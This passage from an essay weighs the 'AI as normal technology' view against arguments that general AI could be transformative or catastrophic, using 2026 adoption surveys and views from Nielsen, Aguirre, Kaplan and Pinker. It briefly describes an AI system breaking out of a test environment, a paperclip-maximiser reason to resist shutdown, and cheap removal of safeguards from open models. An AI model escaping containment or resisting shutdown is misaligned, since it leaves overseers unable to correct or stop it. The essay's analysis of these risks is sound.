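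The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are slight evidence against them, because the AI beat even debaters it had coached. But the AI relied on its writing speed, and the debaters couldn't use AI during the conversation. Persuading someone to change a political opinion is also easier than persuading them to harm themselves.

What would prove the normal-technology view wrong is hard to know. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of it, because the view is about AI's effects and not its abilities. They decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045. They admit that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI learns to improve itself. They also call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, saying that limits on AI lie outside the AI and *should* lie there. A government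 could decide to keep such limits or remove them.

### A new tool or a new population?

Prospect sums up part of Narayanan's case by saying that electricity and the internet changed the world without creating a new species or forcing people to overhaul their laws. Critics reply that a general-purpose mind would be much more like a new species than either of those was.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that skilled, enterprising immigrants fit into an economy quickly, while new technologies can take decades. Immigrants find out what customers want, learn how things work locally, and take a job or start a business, without anyone having to redesign an industry around them. Byrnes argues that a machine able to do everything such people do could fit itself in too.

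On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson described how this might look if engineers could copy human brains into computers. He said factories could make the copies as fast as the machines to run them. The copies would take over people's jobs and multiply rapidly, and wages would fall close to the cost of keeping a worker running. The economy would grow much faster because it would no longer be short of workers. His doubts about UberTool were therefore about one small team outpacing everyone else. He thinks artificial workers could transform the economy even if no single firm controlled them.

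Byrnes's comparison with immigrants has limits. Immigrants have bodies and can usually sign contracts, open bank accounts and appear in court, while an AI would depend on a person or company to do these things for it. Even skilled immigrants can wait years before doing their old jobs again. For example, many countries require foreign doctors to pass local examinations first. Governments could set much stricter rules for AIs.

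*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, suggests that AI could change faster than institutions can respond. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, also from the AI Futures Project, predicts that within two to ten years AI will start a cycle of self-improvement, ending with systems so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about what AI can't do will no longer matter. This argument depends heavily on a feedback loop whose strength is still uncertain.

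Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise writers who treat AGI as an alkahest, the alchemists' imaginary liquid that could dissolve anything. These writers imagine AGI dissolving human institutions and leaving pure progress behind. This is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes that laws and organisations will stop mattering, but it has less force against Byrnes's comparison of AGI to immigrants, because immigrants usually succeed by working within a country's institutions.

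Even a slow transformation could differ in kind from earlier ones. *AI is not normal technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor wrongly infer from the gradual arrival of AI's effects that it resembles past technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* points out that when machines replaced muscles, people moved to work that needed brains, and asks what they would move to if machines replaced brains as well. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more of their time controlling AI systems and deciding what to use them for. That answer is plausible as long as people are better than machines at those tasks.

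### Where the two sides agree

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. They use "strong AGI" to mean systems that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything people do, but more cheaply and quickly. They agree that AI will broadly remain a normal technology until such systems exist, and that strong AGI would not be normal at all if companies built and deployed it within ten years.

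They disagree about whether a laboratory could build one. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a system's general capability depends on its surroundings as well as its design, so developers would need slow feedback from the real world. *AI 2027* forecasts that progress will speed up dramatically once AI does all the research on AI. At the time, its authors' median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

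High benchmark scores can't settle this question, because both sides expected them. Both thought AI might outscore the best humans on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to reliably do the jobs those tests are meant to represent. They also expected that AI would not be making scientific discoveries on its own in early 2029. OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts of October 2026 already make that forecast look doubtful, at least for mathematics, where proofs don't require experiments.

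### What firms were doing in 2026

So far, AI has spread through firms much as the normal-technology view predicts. In the survey that found 69% of firms using AI, executives used it for only 1.5 hours a week. The firms said it had changed little. They expected it to raise their productivity by 1.4% and their output by 0.8%, and to reduce employment by 0.7%, while their employees expected employment to rise by 0.5%.

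Arpitrage also describes a survey by Baslandze, Edwards, Graham and others, in which the share of finance firms investing in AI rose from 59% in 2025 to 82% in 2026. If the two samples are comparable, more than half of the firms that were not investing in 2025 started within a year. But the surveyed firms perceived larger gains than they had achieved. The researchers suspect that the extra revenue will come later, though managers may also be overestimating how much AI helps.

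This resembles the early years of electric factories, when owners bought motors before they knew how to rearrange the work. Firms named workforce training, privacy and the limits of current AI among their remaining obstacles. A more capable system could overcome those limits, and its users might need less training, but customers would still have a right to privacy.

Adoption can be much faster where users understand the technology. OpenAI's researchers, for example, came to rely heavily on AI agents within months. They are an unusual group, since they helped build the agents and their employer pays for the usage. Still, this suggests that people can quickly change how they work when the tools are good enough and nobody has to persuade a cautious manager.

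These figures don't show that a general-purpose mind would spread slowly. *AI 2027* also forecast gradual adoption before strong AGI, so slow adoption in 2026 fits both views. The figures are, however, evidence against the view that systems like today's will transform every office as soon as firms can buy them.

### Who has to fit AI into each job?

The two sides disagree about whether people will still have to direct AI and adapt it to each use. If they do, AI can spread only as fast as managers find uses for it, rearrange the work and check the results. If AI can do those things itself, the history of electricity is a much weaker guide to how fast it will spread.

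Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, make part of this distinction in a mathematical model. They assume that thinking tools replace a worker's skill at carrying out a task. In the model, better tools always raise the value of the skill of spotting opportunities to start or improve something, but may or may not raise the value of the skill of choosing the right action in a given situation. This result applies to tools that need somebody to notice what they are good for. A machine that could also spot opportunities would compete with the people whose judgment becomes more valuable in the model.

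Such a machine might not have to persuade existing firms to change. During electrification, someone building a new factory could give each machine its own motor from the start, while the owner of an old factory had to tear out the shafts first. Similarly, an artificial lawyer wouldn't have to wait for law firms to reorganise if its owner could open a new firm and offer lower prices. This would work only where newcomers can get permission, money and customers. It wouldn't work in air traffic control, for example, where nobody can open a rival service even if the existing one is out of date.

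Current systems fall short of this mainly because they need so much supervision. At Anthropic, for example, people supervised even the research that Claude led.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since helped to write a paper on AI agents that proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy, according to Berkman Klein Center (2026). The difference affects how much supervision a system needs. Suppose two systems each get 90% of a company's tasks right. If one fails only at tasks involving foreign currencies, the company can give those to a person and let the system do the rest unsupervised. If the other's mistakes are scattered at random, somebody has to check all its work. In the joint statement, both sides said they wouldn't be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029, in which case a travel agency using it would still need people to check the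 bookings.

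## What does the argument add to the case that AI could be catastrophic?

A mind that could design a hydrogen bomb could also design a vaccine or do nothing. Predicting a catastrophe from the master trick argument therefore requires further premises about what the mind will do, or what people will do with it.

Amodei compared millions of AI copies to a country of geniuses. According to Dagens' *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, he wrote that this country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world "if for some reason it chose to do so". The master trick argument supports his estimate of the country's chances, but doesn't explain why it would choose to take over.

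Power still matters, because it limits how much harm is possible. That is why Hoel isn't worried about chess programs.

### What each route to catastrophe needs

According to The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026), Amodei's January 2026 essay warns that individuals might use AI to make biological weapons, that AI might "go rogue and overpower humanity", and that it might help authoritarians set up a worldwide dictatorship. Each danger depends on different premises in addition to AI being powerful.

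| Route | What else has to be true | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | The system pursues goals of its own, they conflict with human interests, and people can't correct it | Better training, or a reliable way to stop the system |
| Misuse | Somebody wants to do great harm and gains access | Systems that refuse, or limits on who can use them |
| Concentration of power | A few people control the system and nobody can hold them back | Laws, elections or rival systems |

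The argument that people will lose control of AI depends on all three of its premises. If each had a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true would be 12.5%. In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Someone who thinks people will always be able to correct their machines can accept the whole master trick argument and still reject his estimate.

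Misuse could be catastrophic even if only one person succeeds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one adult in ten million would like to kill as many people as possible. That is 600 of the world's roughly six billion adults. If only one adult in a million has the necessary skill, and skill is unrelated to intent, probably none of the 600 has it. If AI gave that skill to one adult in ten, about 60 of the 600 would have it. This illustrates why Amodei worries about a "disturbed loner" gaining the abilities of a trained virologist. The loner would still need materials and a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues' trial with beginners found no clear sign that the chatbots of 2025 were enough.

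An AI system could concentrate power without malfunctioning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told his followers in September that if companies did learn to control superintelligence, a "tiny handful of people" would command it. Preventing misuse can make the concentration worse, because the simplest way to keep a dangerous system from criminals is to let very few people use it.

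This route also depends least on the master trick argument. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted by Common Dreams, sees no risk that superintelligence is coming and says the danger is the people in control rather than the software. A government can already use AI to watch its citizens. A general-purpose mind would give that government much more power, because the AI could replace the officials and soldiers who might otherwise refuse orders.

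### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) describes AGI as a combination of autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at tasks that need thought). AlphaFold is very competent at one task but has little generality or autonomy. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject but acts only when prompted has generality without much autonomy. Aguirre thinks that only humans currently combine high levels of all three, and that both the value and the danger of AGI come from this combination.

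The master trick argument depends on AI being intelligent and general. Premise 3 also requires the AI to have some autonomy. If copies need constant supervision and one person can supervise ten of them, a million copies need 100,000 supervisors. Copies that can work alone for weeks avoid this limit.

In a list of human abilities, Aguirre separates *agency* (taking actions to reach a goal) from *self-direction* (developing goals of one's own). The master trick argument doesn't require self-direction, because a mind with agency could build rockets on its own even if it didn't choose that goal.

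Aguirre doubts that the two will stay separate. He thinks systems that act independently also tend to follow their own goals, and he calls superhuman general AI "inherently uncontrollable" because people could neither understand nor predict it. The point about prediction is weak, since most people can't predict Magnus Carlsen's next move but can predict that he will try to win. The important question is whether developers know what their system is trying to do. Aguirre's better argument is that a system can behave as if it valued what people want without valuing it, and developers can't easily tell the difference from outside.

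Aguirre proposes that companies build "Tool AI", which would be useful without combining high levels of all three properties. Like Drexler's services, these tools could work together under human oversight. Aguirre expects them to bring large benefits in medicine and science. But a company loses speed each time people have to step in, so competitors would be tempted to remove human oversight. He therefore wants governments to cap the computing power that AI systems can use.

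### Dangerous knowledge in obedient hands

Michael Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk* (2025), thinks the main danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it would confer, whether people or the system itself used it. He thinks the debate pays too much attention to machines that disobey. He had already argued in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) that a perfectly obedient system could do enormous damage on behalf of a group like Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult.

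Aum shows that some people do want to cause a catastrophe. The cult had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them scientists, and tried to bring about the apocalypse it had predicted. Nielsen cites a historian's claim that police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. It had money, time and some expertise, but not enough competence. Superintelligence might supply the competence that such a group lacks.

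Nielsen's argument starts from Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis*, the idea that some cheap and easily made technology could destroy civilisation. Nielsen calls this a "recipe for ruin". He thinks superintelligence would probably find one sooner than people would, and would let small groups use it. In the notation used for premise 4, a recipe for ruin is a destructive tool t whose cost c(t) and delay d(t) are both very small. The atomic bomb isn't one, because it needed enormous plants to produce uranium and plutonium.

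Nielsen admits that nobody knows of any recipe for ruin, but he offers some candidates. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, believed there was a very simple way to build a bomb. Nielsen thinks a lack of nuclear material may have stopped people from trying. Another candidate is *mirror bacteria*, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria, so immune systems might not recognise them. Many of the scientists working towards mirror life have publicly abandoned the work. That example also partly supports Nielsen's critics, because the scientists noticed the danger and stopped in time.

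Nielsen also argues from past surprises. Admiral William Leahy, an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. A recipe for ruin might seem equally absurd until somebody finds it. But the atomic bomb shows only that a very destructive technology can seem impossible before it is built, and Nielsen's argument requires one that is also cheap.

He explains why better evidence is hard to get. If a person can describe a recipe for ruin in detail, people could find it without superintelligence, and anyone who knows of one should keep quiet about it. This is a good reason not to demand a detailed example, but it isn't evidence that such recipes exist.

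If Nielsen is right, making AI obedient won't be enough, and could even make matters worse. Early chatbots were often offensive, so developers had people rate their answers and trained the systems to give answers that people preferred. This made the chatbots more polite and helped ChatGPT succeed, which set off a race to build more powerful systems. Safeguards are also easy to remove from a model that anyone can download. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made one such model far more helpful for obtaining pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

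Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, puts more trust in developers. He writes that whether somebody can use an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and tests, so the risk isn't like a roll of "grim cosmic dice". He and Nielsen could both be right, because a careful company can reduce the danger from its own models but not from a rival's model that has no safeguards.

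### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that the master trick argument doesn't add to the case for catastrophe. Intelligence helps an agent get what it wants, but it is different from wanting power over others. The two often go together in humans because humans evolved in competition with one another, and a designed machine needn't share that history.

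Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, makes a similar case in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, 2026). He says a superintelligent computer would only wait for instructions, since AI systems don't "want" anything. As support, he cites a 2026 incident in which an AI system broke out of a test environment. He counts it as support because the system was carrying out the task people had given it.

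Pinker is right that a wish to dominate doesn't follow from intelligence, but people could lose control of a machine that has no such wish. Skeptic describes Bostrom's best-known example, a machine built to make paperclips. When it runs out of metal, it turns whatever else it can reach, including people, into paperclips. The machine follows its instructions and has no interest in ruling anyone, but it would still have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it would make fewer paperclips if they did.

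The example assumes that the machine pursues one goal without limit. A system that understands English would know that its owner didn't mean this, but developers would still have to train it to care what the owner meant. Kaplan would call any failure to do so a "bug", meaning that the system doesn't faithfully carry out its users' intentions. The master trick argument adds a difference in scale, because a bug in a mind that can design weapons could do far more harm than a bug in a tax program.

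Companies also have reasons to build systems that act by themselves. Nielsen expects independence to make personal assistants, trading systems and military robots more useful and profitable. He doubts that people would refuse to give machines serious power, since the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch nuclear weapons automatically if its leaders were killed. He also does not think switching off a harmful system would be simple once businesses and governments relied on it, though he accepts that laws and institutions could control it if they kept pace.

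### Do attack and defence gain equally?

Kaplan accepts more of the master trick in his other argument. In the Persuasion essay, he suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and asking which sounds more plausible. An AI that can design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against it, or even a universal vaccine. AI might also help prevent an asteroid strike, runaway climate change or mass starvation. Kaplan doubts that intelligence can be measured at all, but this argument still depends on AI being very powerful.

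Hassabis has long drawn hope from the same premise. Aguirre quotes DeepMind's mission as "to solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else". A profile published by the Society of Petroleum Engineers reports that Hassabis expected AGI to master cancer, climate change, energy and financial systems. But he doesn't dismiss the danger. Aguirre points out that Hassabis and the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement that advanced AI poses a risk of human extinction.

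Protection from asteroids can offset very little of the risk from AI. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 3,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping us out each century, we would have had only about a 5% chance of lasting this long, so the true risk is probably lower. This estimate may be too optimistic, since only a surviving species can make it. Curing diseases would be a much larger benefit, but a risk to everyone's survival could still outweigh it.

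Asteroids also don't respond to our defences, while attackers do. Suppose attackers make 60 attempts a year to cause a catastrophe, and each has a 1% chance of getting past the defences. The defences then hold all year with a probability of

0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 55%

If AI makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed but lets attackers make ten times as many, the probability that none succeeds is 0.999⁶⁰⁰, still about 55%, so defence has to improve faster than attack to make the world safer.

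Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on the weapon. In software, defenders can often look for flaws first. Kaplan notes that Anthropic's Mythos reportedly found more than 10,000 severe flaws within hours, and he thinks it could have fixed them almost as quickly. But the owners of the affected computers would still have to install the fixes.

Vaccines are harder. An AI might design one on the first day, but factories would still have to make billions of doses, while the attacker would need only one working virus. If infections doubled every three days, one case would become a billion in 90 days, unless people changed their behaviour. A universal vaccine would avoid this problem if people received it before the attack. Nielsen argues more generally that attack and defence needn't be equally easy. Nuclear weapons, for example, are very hard to defend against.

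Kaplan proposes countering malevolent AI with benevolent AI, and using regulation to encourage good uses and suppress harmful ones. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that the world needs open-source AI "more than ever to defend itself". Open models help defenders who can't afford anything else, but Esvelt found that their safeguards can be removed cheaply.

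Societies have usually dealt with new dangers as they appeared. Nielsen accepts that this has worked for thousands of inventions and expects it to work for AI in the short term. But this approach depends on having time to respond and on surviving the first serious mistake.

### The public debate in autumn 2026

On September 12, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's risks are serious "because it is such a powerful technology". Power alone wouldn't be enough to show that the risks are serious, but he also named loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption as separate risks, and added that commercial competition could make them worse.

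Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the UN Security Council on September 23 that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026). He also warned about concentration of power. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes him as saying that no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to "impose their worldview on everyone else".

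Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, came closest to making the master trick argument on November 22. An Anthropic mathematician had just announced that, working with Claude, he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that Wang wrote that many physicists would consider the discovery of the atomic bomb a "homework problem" by comparison. He concluded that AI is now intelligent enough to surpass people in every field. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he listed the remaining gaps as "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation".

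Raj (2026) notes in *Superintelligence is arriving* that mathematicians were still checking the proof when Wang wrote. Even if the proof is correct, Wang's comparison concerns only the ideas behind the bomb. Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on the kind of know-how, plumbing and experimentation that Wang treats as the remaining details.

Wang also found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are. He may be right, but his concern assumes that the system's goals would differ from ours. He urged the industry not to accept a "handover of society" to AI. The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian complained that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that governments should make it slow down.

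All three men lead AI work at companies that benefit when people believe AI is powerful. Anthropic's shares began trading days before Wang's post, according to Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain”* (2026). But their warnings also help politicians who want to restrict those companies. Senator Bernie Sanders, who introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence, responded to Wang's post by repeating his call for a ban.
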